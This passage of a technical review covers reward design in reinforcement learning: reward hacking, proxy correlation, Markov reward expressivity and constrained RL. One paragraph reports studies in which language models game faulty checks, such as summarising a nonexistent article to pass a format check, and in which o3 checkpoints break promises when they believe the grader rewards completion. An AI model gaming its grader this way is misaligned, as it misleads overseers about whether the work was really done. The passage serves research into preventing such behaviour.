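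Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a phase transition. Testing a reward on a small agent first can miss the problem, because the small agent can do well on both the proxy and the true reward even when a larger one would do well only on the proxy. Factors other than network size also reduced the true reward. In Riverraid, it rose and then fell with longer training on a misweighted reward. In the traffic simulator, finer control over acceleration lowered it while leaving the proxy about the same.

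Greater capability did not always reduce performance on the true objective. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks also did better on the true objective, the game score. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely.

Because the drops come without warning, Pan and colleagues tried to detect them by comparing each new policy with a trusted one and flagging large differences in how the two act. On a scale where guessing scores 50%, a detector that averaged the differences scored 89% on one traffic task but 45% on the COVID task. Another that used the range of the differences scored 88% on the COVID task but 57% on a different traffic task. A designer would have to choose which detector to trust before finding out what had gone wrong.

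Large language models also exploit faulty objectives, and reinforcement learning makes them do so more often. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) put models in eight settings where an unintended action scores well. In one, a task file is empty and the automatic check looks only at the format of the answers, so a model can pass by summarising an article that doesn't exist. Every model tested, including Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, exploited most of the settings at least some of the time. In four pairs of open-weight models, reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate by between 32% and 170%. Instructions not to exploit the task reduced the rate but did not eliminate exploitation. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act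 on beliefs about their grader, the process that scores their outputs. They trained two copies of an OpenAI o3 checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership values finishing the task. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise and finishing a task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The checkpoints came from a run without safety training, so the released model may behave differently.

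### Cases from physical control

In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, many of them from the researchers involved. They distinguish reward hacking caused by a flawed reward from reward hacking caused by an environment with too few constraints, such as a simulator with a bug. The usual remedy is to change the reward in the first case and repair the environment in the second. They admit that the boundary between the two is fuzzy.

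In one case, a robot hand had to grasp an object. People watched video clips and judged which of two attempts came closer to success, and the robot learned from their choices. It learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to hold the object without touching it. In Pan and colleagues' terms, this is an error of scope, because the judges saw the scene from only one angle. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

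A less obvious case arose with PAIRED, a method Dennis and colleagues published in 2020. An adversary, itself a learning program, sets the conditions under which two other agents practise. Its reward is the second agent's score minus the first's. A large gap is meant to mark a task that is possible but that the first agent has not yet mastered, which makes it good practice. Dennis and colleagues tried this on simulated robots, with an adversary that could change the resistance of a joint during an episode. The adversary applied noticeably stronger forces to the first agent and made the task easier for the second. This widened the gap without giving the first agent useful practice. The researchers never fully worked out how the adversary told the two agents apart; possibly they moved differently enough for it to recognise them from their current state.

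Better optimisation can also produce behaviour that nobody has seen before. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues reported that the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that researchers had used for years, learned to cartwheel. It scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator.

### Hackability

The cartwheel is one of the examples that Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give of how unpredictable training can be. Since designers can't foresee which policies training will find, they asked when a proxy would be safe whatever it finds. They call a true reward and a proxy hackable if there are two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

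$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')$$

If no such pair exists, a change that raises the proxy return can never lower the true return, and the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. One proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, and another rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom.

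| What the robot cleans | True reward | Attic only | Attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic, one day in ten | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would rather have those two rooms cleaned. The other proxy leaves out the kitchen but is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because the proxy and the owner never rank any two of the eight possible choices of rooms in opposite orders.

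The last row shows how easily the pair becomes hackable if the robot may also act at random. Suppose it cleans only the attic, with a probability of one in ten each day. The second proxy ranks this above cleaning the kitchen every day, by 0.1 to 0, while the owner prefers the kitchen, by 1 to 0.1.

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because expected return is linear in the visitation distribution, so each reward defines a direction in the space of visitation distributions along which its return rises fastest. If the directions for two rewards differ, some small step raises the return of one and lowers that of the other. Such a step needs only a little room in every direction,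 which exists even among policies that are close to the best, so limiting the search to policies that do well on the proxy doesn't prevent hacking. In a finite set of policies, however, such as the eight choices of rooms, there is always some unhackable proxy whose ranking differs from that of the true reward.

Potential-based shaping passes this test because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but hardly anything else passes. Jueng's reward of +5 for falling into the pit fails, although its best policy is the right one. It ranks falling in (a return of 4.0) above pacing up and down forever (−2), whereas under the original reward of −10, pacing is better because falling in has a return of about −8.9.

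The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a pair of policies even if training would never reach either. It also counts behaviour that scores very well on the true reward and poorly on the proxy, though they note that an agent learning to wash dishes, for example, is very unlikely to solve climate change. A hackable proxy may therefore do no harm in practice. But the theorem rules out a simplified reward that stays safe under any amount of optimisation over all policies, so a designer has to restrict the policies, limit the optimisation, or specify the behaviour without a reward.

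### What happens to quantities the reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) showed that optimisation can use up whatever the reward doesn't mention, which a designer might expect training to leave alone. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of each is better. The attributes compete for limited resources, and the agent's objective includes only some of them.

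In one example, the designer of a content recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy is revenue plus engagement quality, since the other two are harder to measure.

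Suppose that the system starts with 3 each for revenue and quality and 6.4 each for diversity and well-being, and that no attribute can fall below zero. The true value, which is the total of all four, is 18.8. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and quality, the proxy and the true value rise together until all four attributes equal 5, where the true value reaches its maximum of 20. The proxy is then only 10 and can still grow to 14.1, its peak, when revenue and quality are 7.07 each and the other two are zero. At that point the true value is also 14.1, well below where it started.

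Whenever an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the agent can reduce it and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. So if optimisation settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. The harm depends on how low that minimum is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which the true value can fall without limit. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. This tends to happen when each further gain in an attribute adds less value or takes more resources.

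For a robot rewarded only for speed, the omitted attributes might be energy use, motor wear and steady footing. The model applies to the extent that speed competes with them. The robot may gain some omitted qualities without being rewarded for them, for example if the fastest gait is also a smooth one.

A proxy that includes every attribute people care about can still be catastrophic. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to agents with such a proxy and finds conditions under which this happens.

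Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is for the agent to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is difficult because the omitted attributes form a long list that nobody has written down. The second is for the designer to update the proxy regularly, so that it always contains the attributes that currently matter most. This works if the agent does not waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with the updates. If the agent may destroy value for a tiny gain in the proxy, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch the agent off at once.

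### Why a good correlation breaks down

Designers often choose a proxy because it tracks the goal in behaviour they have seen, but this does not reliably predict what happens when an agent optimises the proxy. In most of the environments that Pan and colleagues tested, reward hacking occurred even though the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated.

Suppose the proxy rewards speed, the true reward is what the designer would give each step, and a half-trained robot divides its time as follows.

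| Behaviour | Share of steps | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Trotting | 49.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Dragging its hind legs | 0.1% | 1.1 | −1 |

Over these steps, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.99. But the policy with the highest proxy return drags its hind legs all the time, and its true reward is −1 per step. The proxy was already wrong about steps with dragging, but these were only one in a thousand, too rare to affect the correlation much. Optimisation raised their share to 100%.

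This is a case of Goodhart's law, according to which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the mechanism by splitting a reward into a true part and a spurious part. Selecting for a high total also selects for a high spurious part.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, defined reward hacking in terms of this breakdown. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving or the half-trained robot above. A function counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This is less strict than the definition of Skalse and colleagues, because a mediocre policy doesn't count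 as hacking if it does better than the base policy.

Their remedy is to penalise a policy for visiting states and actions that are rare under the base policy:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi, \tilde R) - \lambda \sqrt{\chi^2(d_\pi \,\|\, d_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}\!\left[\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

Here $J$ is the average proxy reward per step, and $d_\pi$ and $d_{\text{base}}$ are the visitation distributions of the two policies. The theory gives $\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy, so the penalty grows as the correlation $r$ weakens.

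For the robot, $\lambda$ is 0.066. A policy that always drags visits dragging steps 1,000 times as often as the base policy, so its $\chi^2$ is 999, the square root of which is 31.6. Its score is 1.1 − 2.1 = −1.0. A policy that always trots only doubles the share of trotting steps, so its $\chi^2$ is about 1. Its score is 0.93, so trotting now scores higher than dragging.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in three of the simulators from Pan and colleagues' study. The table shows the true reward, with the traffic and glucose values in thousands.

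| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The penalty prevented hacking in all three environments. It also recovered most of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose, but very little in the pandemic simulator. The glucose results depend on which goal counts as the true one. Laidlaw and colleagues took the patient's health as the true reward and the cost of insulin as the proxy. Pan and colleagues had done the reverse, with a patient in mind who could not easily pay.

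A more common penalty, which developers of language models use, compares the actions that two policies choose in the same state rather than the states they visit. In the glucose simulator, the best penalty of this type scored −73.4, slightly worse than the base policy. Slightly lower doses of insulin look harmless individually, but together they take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Small changes in a robot's joint commands can also add up to a very different gait.

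The method needs a base policy that already behaves tolerably. If a robot has only ever stood still, a penalty for departing from that behaviour would discourage the trotting its designer wants. Laidlaw and colleagues reported results for the penalty weight that did best on the true reward, which a designer normally can't measure during training.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, drop the reliance on a single proxy. They consider every reward function that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the base policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. If $\hat R$ is the proxy, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, the worst-case improvement over the base policy is

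$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[\hat R] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(d_\pi \,\|\, d_{\text{base}}) - \mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[\hat R]^2}$$

in standard deviations of the true reward. For the robot that always trots, this guarantees an improvement of 0.98, compared with 0.87 from the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues. The actual improvement is 1.00. For the robot that always drags, the formula gives −2.98, which is exactly how far its true reward falls.

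In experiments, the new method had better worst-case returns than the earlier one and competitive true rewards. Both methods estimate the ratio of the two policies' visits with a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell the policies' steps apart. The original version of the earlier method trained its discriminator too little, so the policy still visited states that the base policy never reached. Training the discriminator more reduced these visits. A variant of the new method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the designer can see from its worst-case weights which features the policy is most likely to neglect.

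Other methods try to identify untrustworthy rewards directly. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the reward wherever value estimates or human ratings disagree. This misses reward errors that produce no disagreement, such as when a speed reward that omits foot contacts gives the dragging robot a high score.

Liu and colleagues still have to choose $r$ and know of no principled way to do it. They tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. A designer could instead ask people to rate a sample of steps from the base policy and compare the ratings with the proxy. But in the robot example, a sample of 500 steps would miss the dragging about 60% of the time, and the estimated correlation would then be 1.

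## Deciding whether a reward can express the behaviour

Tuning a reward only makes sense if some version of it can express the intended behaviour. Designers normally use a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps on the next state. A non-Markov reward can also depend on earlier events in the run. Some behaviours can't be expressed by any Markov reward, and a designer who doesn't know this can keep adjusting weights indefinitely.

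### The reward hypothesis

The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton proposed in 2004, is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. If it holds, a suitable reward exists for every behaviour a designer could want, but finding it may still be very hard, as it was for many participants in the gridworld study by Booth and colleagues.

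In *Reward is enough* (2021), Sutton, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup argued that maximising reward is sufficient to produce intelligence, including perception, language and social skills. This differs from the reward hypothesis, which concerns whether a reward can capture a given goal. A robot could learn to see and plan by maximising a reward that fails to capture what its designer wants. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that an agent with conflicting objectives needs a separate reward for each.

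### Three ways to state a task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested the reward hypothesis by imagining a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice has a task in mind, and Bob will maximise whatever reward she writes. Whether a reward can convey the task depends on what counts as a task, so they considered three definitions:

- A set of acceptable policies. The reward must give each of them a higher return than any other policy.
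- An ordering of policies, such as trotting above shuffling and shuffling above falling over. Alice may leave some pairs unranked.
- An ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. Alice might want Bob to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or failing that a subgoal in under twenty.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" (Abel et al., 2021) considers three definitions of a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of trajectories. It proves that each definition includes tasks that no Markov reward captures. One such task is to cross a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state is only the agent's position, the reward for moving north from a given square cannot depend on whether the agent moved north before.

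### A robot that must not limp

The smallest example that Abel and colleagues give has two states and two actions. To turn it into a gait, suppose that a robot alternates between a left beat and a right beat, and takes either a long or a short step on each. This makes four policies: long-long, long-short, short-long and short-short. Let $x_a$ be the reward for step $a$ on the left beat and $y_b$ the reward for step $b$ on the right. If the robot starts on the left beat, its return is

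$$V(a,b) = \frac{x_a + \gamma\, y_b}{1-\gamma^2}$$

Whatever the four rewards are, it follows that

$$V(\text{long, long}) + V(\text{short, short}) = V(\text{long, short}) + V(\text{short, long})$$

Suppose the designer accepts any gait with at least one long step. If the three acceptable gaits all have the same return $v$, then by the equation short-short also has return $v$. Any reward that makes the acceptable gaits equally good therefore makes the unacceptable one optimal too.

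Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker criterion, "range", which lets acceptable policies have different returns as long as each return is higher than that of every unacceptable policy. A reward of 1 for a long step and 0 for a short one meets this criterion. With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are 100 for long-long, about 50 for each mixed gait and 0 for short-short. However, training will now favour long-long, although the designer had no preference among the three acceptable gaits.

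The weaker criterion does not help if the designer wants a robot that doesn't limp. The long-long and short-short gaits are then acceptable, and the mixed gaits are not. Both acceptable gaits would need higher returns than both limping ones, but the equation makes the two pairs' total returns equal for any choice of rewards and discount factor.

This obstacle is general. Under a Markov reward, an algorithm can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing the policy's action in one state at a time, without lowering the return. Any two acceptable policies must therefore be linked by a chain of such changes that never passes through an unacceptable policy. To get from long-long to short-short, the robot must change one beat first, which produces a limp.

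For small problems, a computer can determine whether a suitable reward exists. Once a policy's visitation distribution is known, its return is linear in the rewards, so "this policy beats that one" is a linear inequality. Abel and colleagues compute the visitation distributions of the acceptable policies and of the policies that differ from one of them in a single state. Linear programming then finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities, or shows that none exist. The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, provided that rewards can take any value. If the designer restricts them to a fixed list, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient general method. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, by the same researchers, suggests that when no suitable reward exists, the state may leave out something the task needs.

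They also generated random tasks, each defined by a set of acceptable policies, in environments with about four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Designers don't choose tasks at random, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the problem arises in practice. The method also needs a list of states and exact transition probabilities, which nobody has for a walking robot.

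### Goals as preferences over histories

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, object to defining a goal by the policies that pursue it. Two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches produce identical behaviour, yet a set of acceptable policies can include one and exclude the other. Abel and colleagues count this among the tasks that no reward captures, but it is hard to see what a designer would lose by being unable to express it. Bowling and colleagues also adopt the computer scientist John McCarthy's description of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. A goal that already specifies the policy leaves the agent nothing to compute.

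They define a goal as a preference between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, or between gambles over histories. One policy is better than another if, from some point on, the designer always prefers the histories it produces. A designer can still want a particular gait, because the history includes the robot's movements.

Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward captures such a preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. The first four in the table come from the rational choice theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s.

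| Axiom | What it requires | A goal it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two outcomes, the designer prefers one or is indifferent | Values the designer considers impossible to compare, such as justice and mercy |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferences that go round in a circle |
| Independence | The preference between A and B stays the same when the same chance of C is mixed into both | A limit on how often the robot may fall |
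| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Safety so important that no gain in speed justifies any added risk |
| Temporal γ-indifference | An earlier step scales the difference between two futures by a fixed factor, which cannot be negative | Steps of equal length, where the best next step depends on the last one |

The last axiom is the new one, and it allows the discount factor to depend on the step. If $t$ is a single step, $h$ is the history that follows and $u$ measures how good a history is, the axioms together imply

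$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1. The difference between two futures $A$ and $B$ after step $t$ is therefore $\gamma(t)\,[u(A)-u(B)]$. A step can make the difference matter less, or not at all, but it cannot reverse it. The robot that must not limp needs a reversal: after a long step, another long step is better than a short one, while after a short step the short one is better.

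The theorem gives conditions under which Sutton's hypothesis holds, rather than a yes-or-no answer. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) conclude in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that anyone who writes a Markov reward has accepted all five axioms, whether or not they suit the goal. Completeness, for example, requires a designer to compare a walk on the beach with a breakfast. This is seldom a problem for a trotting robot, since most designers are willing to trade some speed for some smoothness. Independence and temporal indifference are more likely to cause problems.

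### Several objectives, risk and possibility

The axioms are hard to check against a real specification. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead studies three kinds of task that designers often care about. The paper requires a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just to put the right one first.

Whether a reward can express a behaviour depends heavily on the criterion used. Any single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some Markov reward. The designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the action that policy would take, and 0 otherwise, but this requires knowing the policy in advance. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter criterion, that the reward must also correctly rank the imperfect policies that training finds, because training on a complex problem rarely finds the best one. As with hackability,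 though, misranked policies do no harm if training never produces them.

**Several objectives.** Suppose the robot should move as fast as possible while falling in at most 10% of its runs. With a careful gait, it never falls and averages 0.4 metres per second. With a hasty gait, it averages 1.0 metres per second but falls in 20% of runs, so the designer prefers the careful gait. Now suppose the robot tosses a coin before each run and stands still on heads.

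| Policy | Runs with a fall | Average speed (m/s) | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful gait | 0% | 0.4 | Yes |
| Hasty gait | 20% | 1.0 | No |
| Careful gait or standing still | 0% | 0.2 | Yes |
| Hasty gait or standing still | 10% | 0.5 | Yes |

With the coin, the designer prefers the hasty gait. No reward can match both this preference and the opposite one without the coin, because the coin averages each gait's return with the return for standing still. Whichever gait has the higher return without the coin therefore also has the higher return with it.

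Skalse and Abate prove that if any Markov reward can reproduce the policy ranking from a rule for combining objectives, then a weighted sum of the original rewards can too. Except in trivial cases, no Markov reward can reproduce the ranking from a rule that uses thresholds or strict priorities, or from one that judges a policy by its worst objective.

A weighted sum of objectives can also fail to select a compromise, as Vamplew and colleagues point out. Suppose a robot's gaits are scored on speed and quietness, and the three available gaits score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). With weights $w$ and $1-w$, the compromise always scores 4, while the better of the two extremes scores at least 5, so no weights select the compromise. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the designer cares about average performance or about each run. Choosing between the extremes with equal probability on each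 run gives an average of 5 on both measures, which beats the compromise, but every run is then either slow or loud.

**Risk.** Suppose one gait always scores 5, and another scores 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. The second has the higher average, 5.5, but a cautious designer may prefer the first. Economists model this caution by applying a function that flattens out, such as the square root, to the total score. The reliable gait is then worth 2.24 and the risky one 1.66 on average. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward has a return equal to the square root of another Markov reward's return. If two Markov rewards rank all trajectories in the same order, their returns can differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor.

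The proof assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5, which nearly all designers use. It also covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including those that cannot occur in the environment. A suitable reward does exist in some environments, but that reward may fail in any other.

Skalse and Abate call a task "modal" if it depends on what the agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is the instruction that the agent should always be able to return to its starting point. A warehouse robot would break this rule by stepping off a ledge it couldn't climb back up, even if it had no reason to go back. For any one warehouse, the designer could list the places of no return and penalise the robot for entering them. But the same penalty would be wrong in a warehouse where a ramp beside the ledge lets the robot return. Skalse and Abate prove that every modal task has a suitable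 reward in each separate environment, but that no single reward works in all of them if the task is truly modal.

They think the environment-by-environment solution goes against the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let designers specify tasks for environments they don't know in detail. This matters less when training happens in a simulator, because a program can search the simulator for places the robot can't get back from. But the designer would have to repeat the search for every new layout, and rely on the simulator being accurate about which ledges the real robot can climb.

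### Adding memory to the state

The standard reply to these results is that the state contained too little information. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their negative results depend on restricting the reward to the current step. In the limping example, it is enough to add one bit to the state, recording whether the last step was long or short. The designer can then give a reward of 1 for a step that matches the last one and 0 for a step that doesn't. The long-long and short-short gaits receive the full reward, and the limping gaits receive nothing after the first step.

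Designers of walking robots routinely add variables to the state to make a reward Markov. The trot reward's penalty on jerky movement compares the current joint commands with the previous ones, so it is Markov only if the state includes the previous commands. For the foot-contact term, the state must also include a clock that records where the robot is in its two-beat cycle.

Adding memory to the state also lets a reward express the cautious designer's square root. If the state records the total score so far, the reward for each step can be the resulting change in the square root of that total. A step that raises the total from 4 to 9 gets a reward of $\sqrt{9}-\sqrt{4}=1$. Over an undiscounted run, these rewards add up to the square root of the final total. More generally, Bowling and colleagues show that the four older axioms are enough if the reward may depend on the whole history.

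However, each extra yes-or-no fact the agent remembers doubles the number of states. Twelve such facts, one for each joint of the robot, multiply the number of states by 4,096. Remembering the full history is infeasible even in small problems, since an agent that chooses among four directions can produce about a trillion sequences of moves in twenty steps. Learning also slows down, because the agent has to discover what to do in each combination of situation and memory. The policy usually needs to read the memory too, because a robot can't match the length of its last step without knowing what that length was.

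The designer must also know what to record. *Rewarding Behaviors* automates part of this work. The designer attaches rewards to statements about the past, written in temporal logic (a formal language for describing the order of events), and an algorithm adds the necessary memory to the state. Reward machines, which track progress through a task, are a more recent version of the same idea.

More memory doesn't help with a limit on the share of runs that end in a fall, because the record of one run contains nothing about the others. It also doesn't help with requirements about what could have happened, because the record contains only what did happen. For such requirements the designer has to give up the single Markov reward and the guarantee that standard algorithms apply, but efficient methods may still be available. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) lists constrained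 and risk-sensitive objectives as more expressive than Markov reward and compatible with dynamic programming, which computes the value of each state from the values of the states that follow it. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for some tasks of each of the three kinds they studied, though most of these algorithms handle only one objective.

The restriction is easy to overlook when the designer doesn't write the reward. Many methods for learning a reward from data assume that a Markov reward can express the goal, as *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes in its comparison of 17 ways of stating an objective.

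### A test for a requirement

Before writing a reward term, a designer can ask whether the requirement concerns single steps, the history of a run, frequencies across runs, or what could have happened. The wording alone often doesn't settle this. "The robot should not fall" has at least four readings:

| What the requirement concerns | What the designer may mean | Can a Markov reward express it? |
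|---|---|---|
| Single steps | Every fall is bad, and a fall costs as much as a certain amount of lost speed | Yes, with a penalty for each fall |
| The history of a run | One fall is acceptable, but a second is not | Yes, if the state records whether the robot has already fallen |
| Frequencies across runs | The robot may fall in at most one run in ten | No. A penalty can make falls rarer, but it cannot set the limit, so the designer needs a constraint or an objective over the visitation distribution |
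| What could have happened | The robot should never be in a posture from which a light push would topple it | Only for one known environment at a time |

A requirement on how often something happens within a single run depends on the history of that run, so it can be handled by recording the history in the state. If the robot must look at a marker for 90% of every run, the state can hold a running count of the time steps it spends looking, and the reward can depend on the count at the end. This doesn't work if the 90% is an average over many runs, because no count across runs is available during any one of them.

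A designer can sometimes replace a requirement about what could happen with one about what actually happens. For example, if the simulator pushes a robot at random during training, a precarious posture leads to falls, and an ordinary penalty for falling discourages that posture. The robot then learns to withstand the kinds of pushes the designer simulated, but it may not withstand others.

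## Stating requirements as constraints or logical rules

A designer who uses an ordinary reward to limit a robot to "at most one fall in ten runs" has to keep retraining it with different penalties for falling. Constrained reinforcement learning takes the limit as an input and adjusts the penalty during training. Designers can use temporal logic and reward machines for requirements about order, such as "lift this pair of feet, then the other".

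### How a limit sets its own penalty

A constrained Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with extra cost functions $C_1, \dots, C_K$, each with a limit $d_k$. A cost function measures something the designer wants to keep low, such as time spent in lava. If $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return and $J_{C_k}(\pi)$ is the expected discounted sum of cost $k$, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k, \quad k = 1, \dots, K$$

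A common way to solve it uses the Lagrangian, which combines the reward and the limits in one expression:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k \big(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k\big)$$

The numbers $\lambda_k$ are the Lagrange multipliers. If a policy exceeds limit $k$, the bracket is positive, and the minimisation can make the penalty arbitrarily large by increasing $\lambda_k$. If the policy stays below the limit, the minimum is at $\lambda_k = 0$ and the penalty is zero.

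Training alternates between the two sides. First, any standard algorithm improves the policy on the reward $R - \sum_k \lambda_k C_k$, which has the same form as a hand-weighted sum. Then each multiplier moves in proportion to how far the measured cost $\hat J_{C_k}$ is from its limit:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(\hat J_{C_k} - d_k)\big)$$

Suppose an agent spends 4% of its recent steps in lava, the limit is 1%, and the step size $\eta$ is 5. The multiplier rises by 5 × (0.04 − 0.01) = 0.15, for example from 0.50 to 0.65, so each step in lava now carries a penalty of 0.65. If the rate later drops to 0.6%, the multiplier falls by 0.02, which gives the main task slightly more relative weight in the agent's objective.

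A constraint can select policies that no fixed penalty singles out. In the earlier example of the careful gait (0.4 metres per second, no falls) and the hasty one (1.0, with falls in 20% of runs), the best policy under a 10% limit on falls uses each gait in half of its runs and averages 0.7 metres per second. Under a penalty of $\lambda$ per fall, the hasty gait scores $1.0 - 0.2\lambda$ and the careful one 0.4. The hasty gait therefore scores higher when $\lambda$ is below 3 and the careful one when it is above 3, while at exactly 3 every mixture of the two ties. Roy and colleagues note that the best policy in a constrained problem may have to be random. During training, the multiplier may stay near 3 while the policy switches between the gaits, so the designer should measure the fall rate of the final policy.

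### Limits as frequencies

Limits can be as hard to choose as weights if the costs have no natural scale. Roy and colleagues mention an earlier study whose researchers first had to train an agent without constraints to learn what values the costs normally took. Roy and colleagues instead allow only indicator costs, which are 1 when a certain behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The expected discounted sum of an indicator is $Z$ times the probability of the behaviour under the visitation distribution. Dividing the limit by $Z$ puts it between 0 and 1, so the designer can read it as a share of steps. In practice, they drop the discounting and average the indicator over a recent batch. With their batch of 2,000 steps, a 1% limit on lava allows 20 steps in lava.

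In the arena that defeated their grid search over penalty weights, they set these limits:

| Requirement | What counts against it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the marker | Marker outside the field of view | 10% of steps |
| Stay on the ground | Agent in the air | 40% of steps |
| Stay out of lava | Agent standing in lava | 1% of steps |
| Keep to the speed limit | Speed above 75% of the maximum | 1% of steps |
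| Keep the battery charged | Energy below the minimum | 1% of steps |

Multipliers have a weakness of their own. If the agent takes a long time to discover how to meet a requirement, its multiplier keeps growing, and the updates to the policy become so large that learning breaks down. Roy and colleagues demonstrated this with an impossible requirement, never to touch the ground, which they replaced with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. By then the agent's performance had collapsed. Their remedy is to make the weights sum to one:

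$$\lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}, \qquad \lambda_0 = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k$$

Training now adjusts the parameters $z_k$ while $a_0$ stays fixed, and $\lambda_0$ is the weight on the main reward. With this change, the same test no longer destabilised learning.

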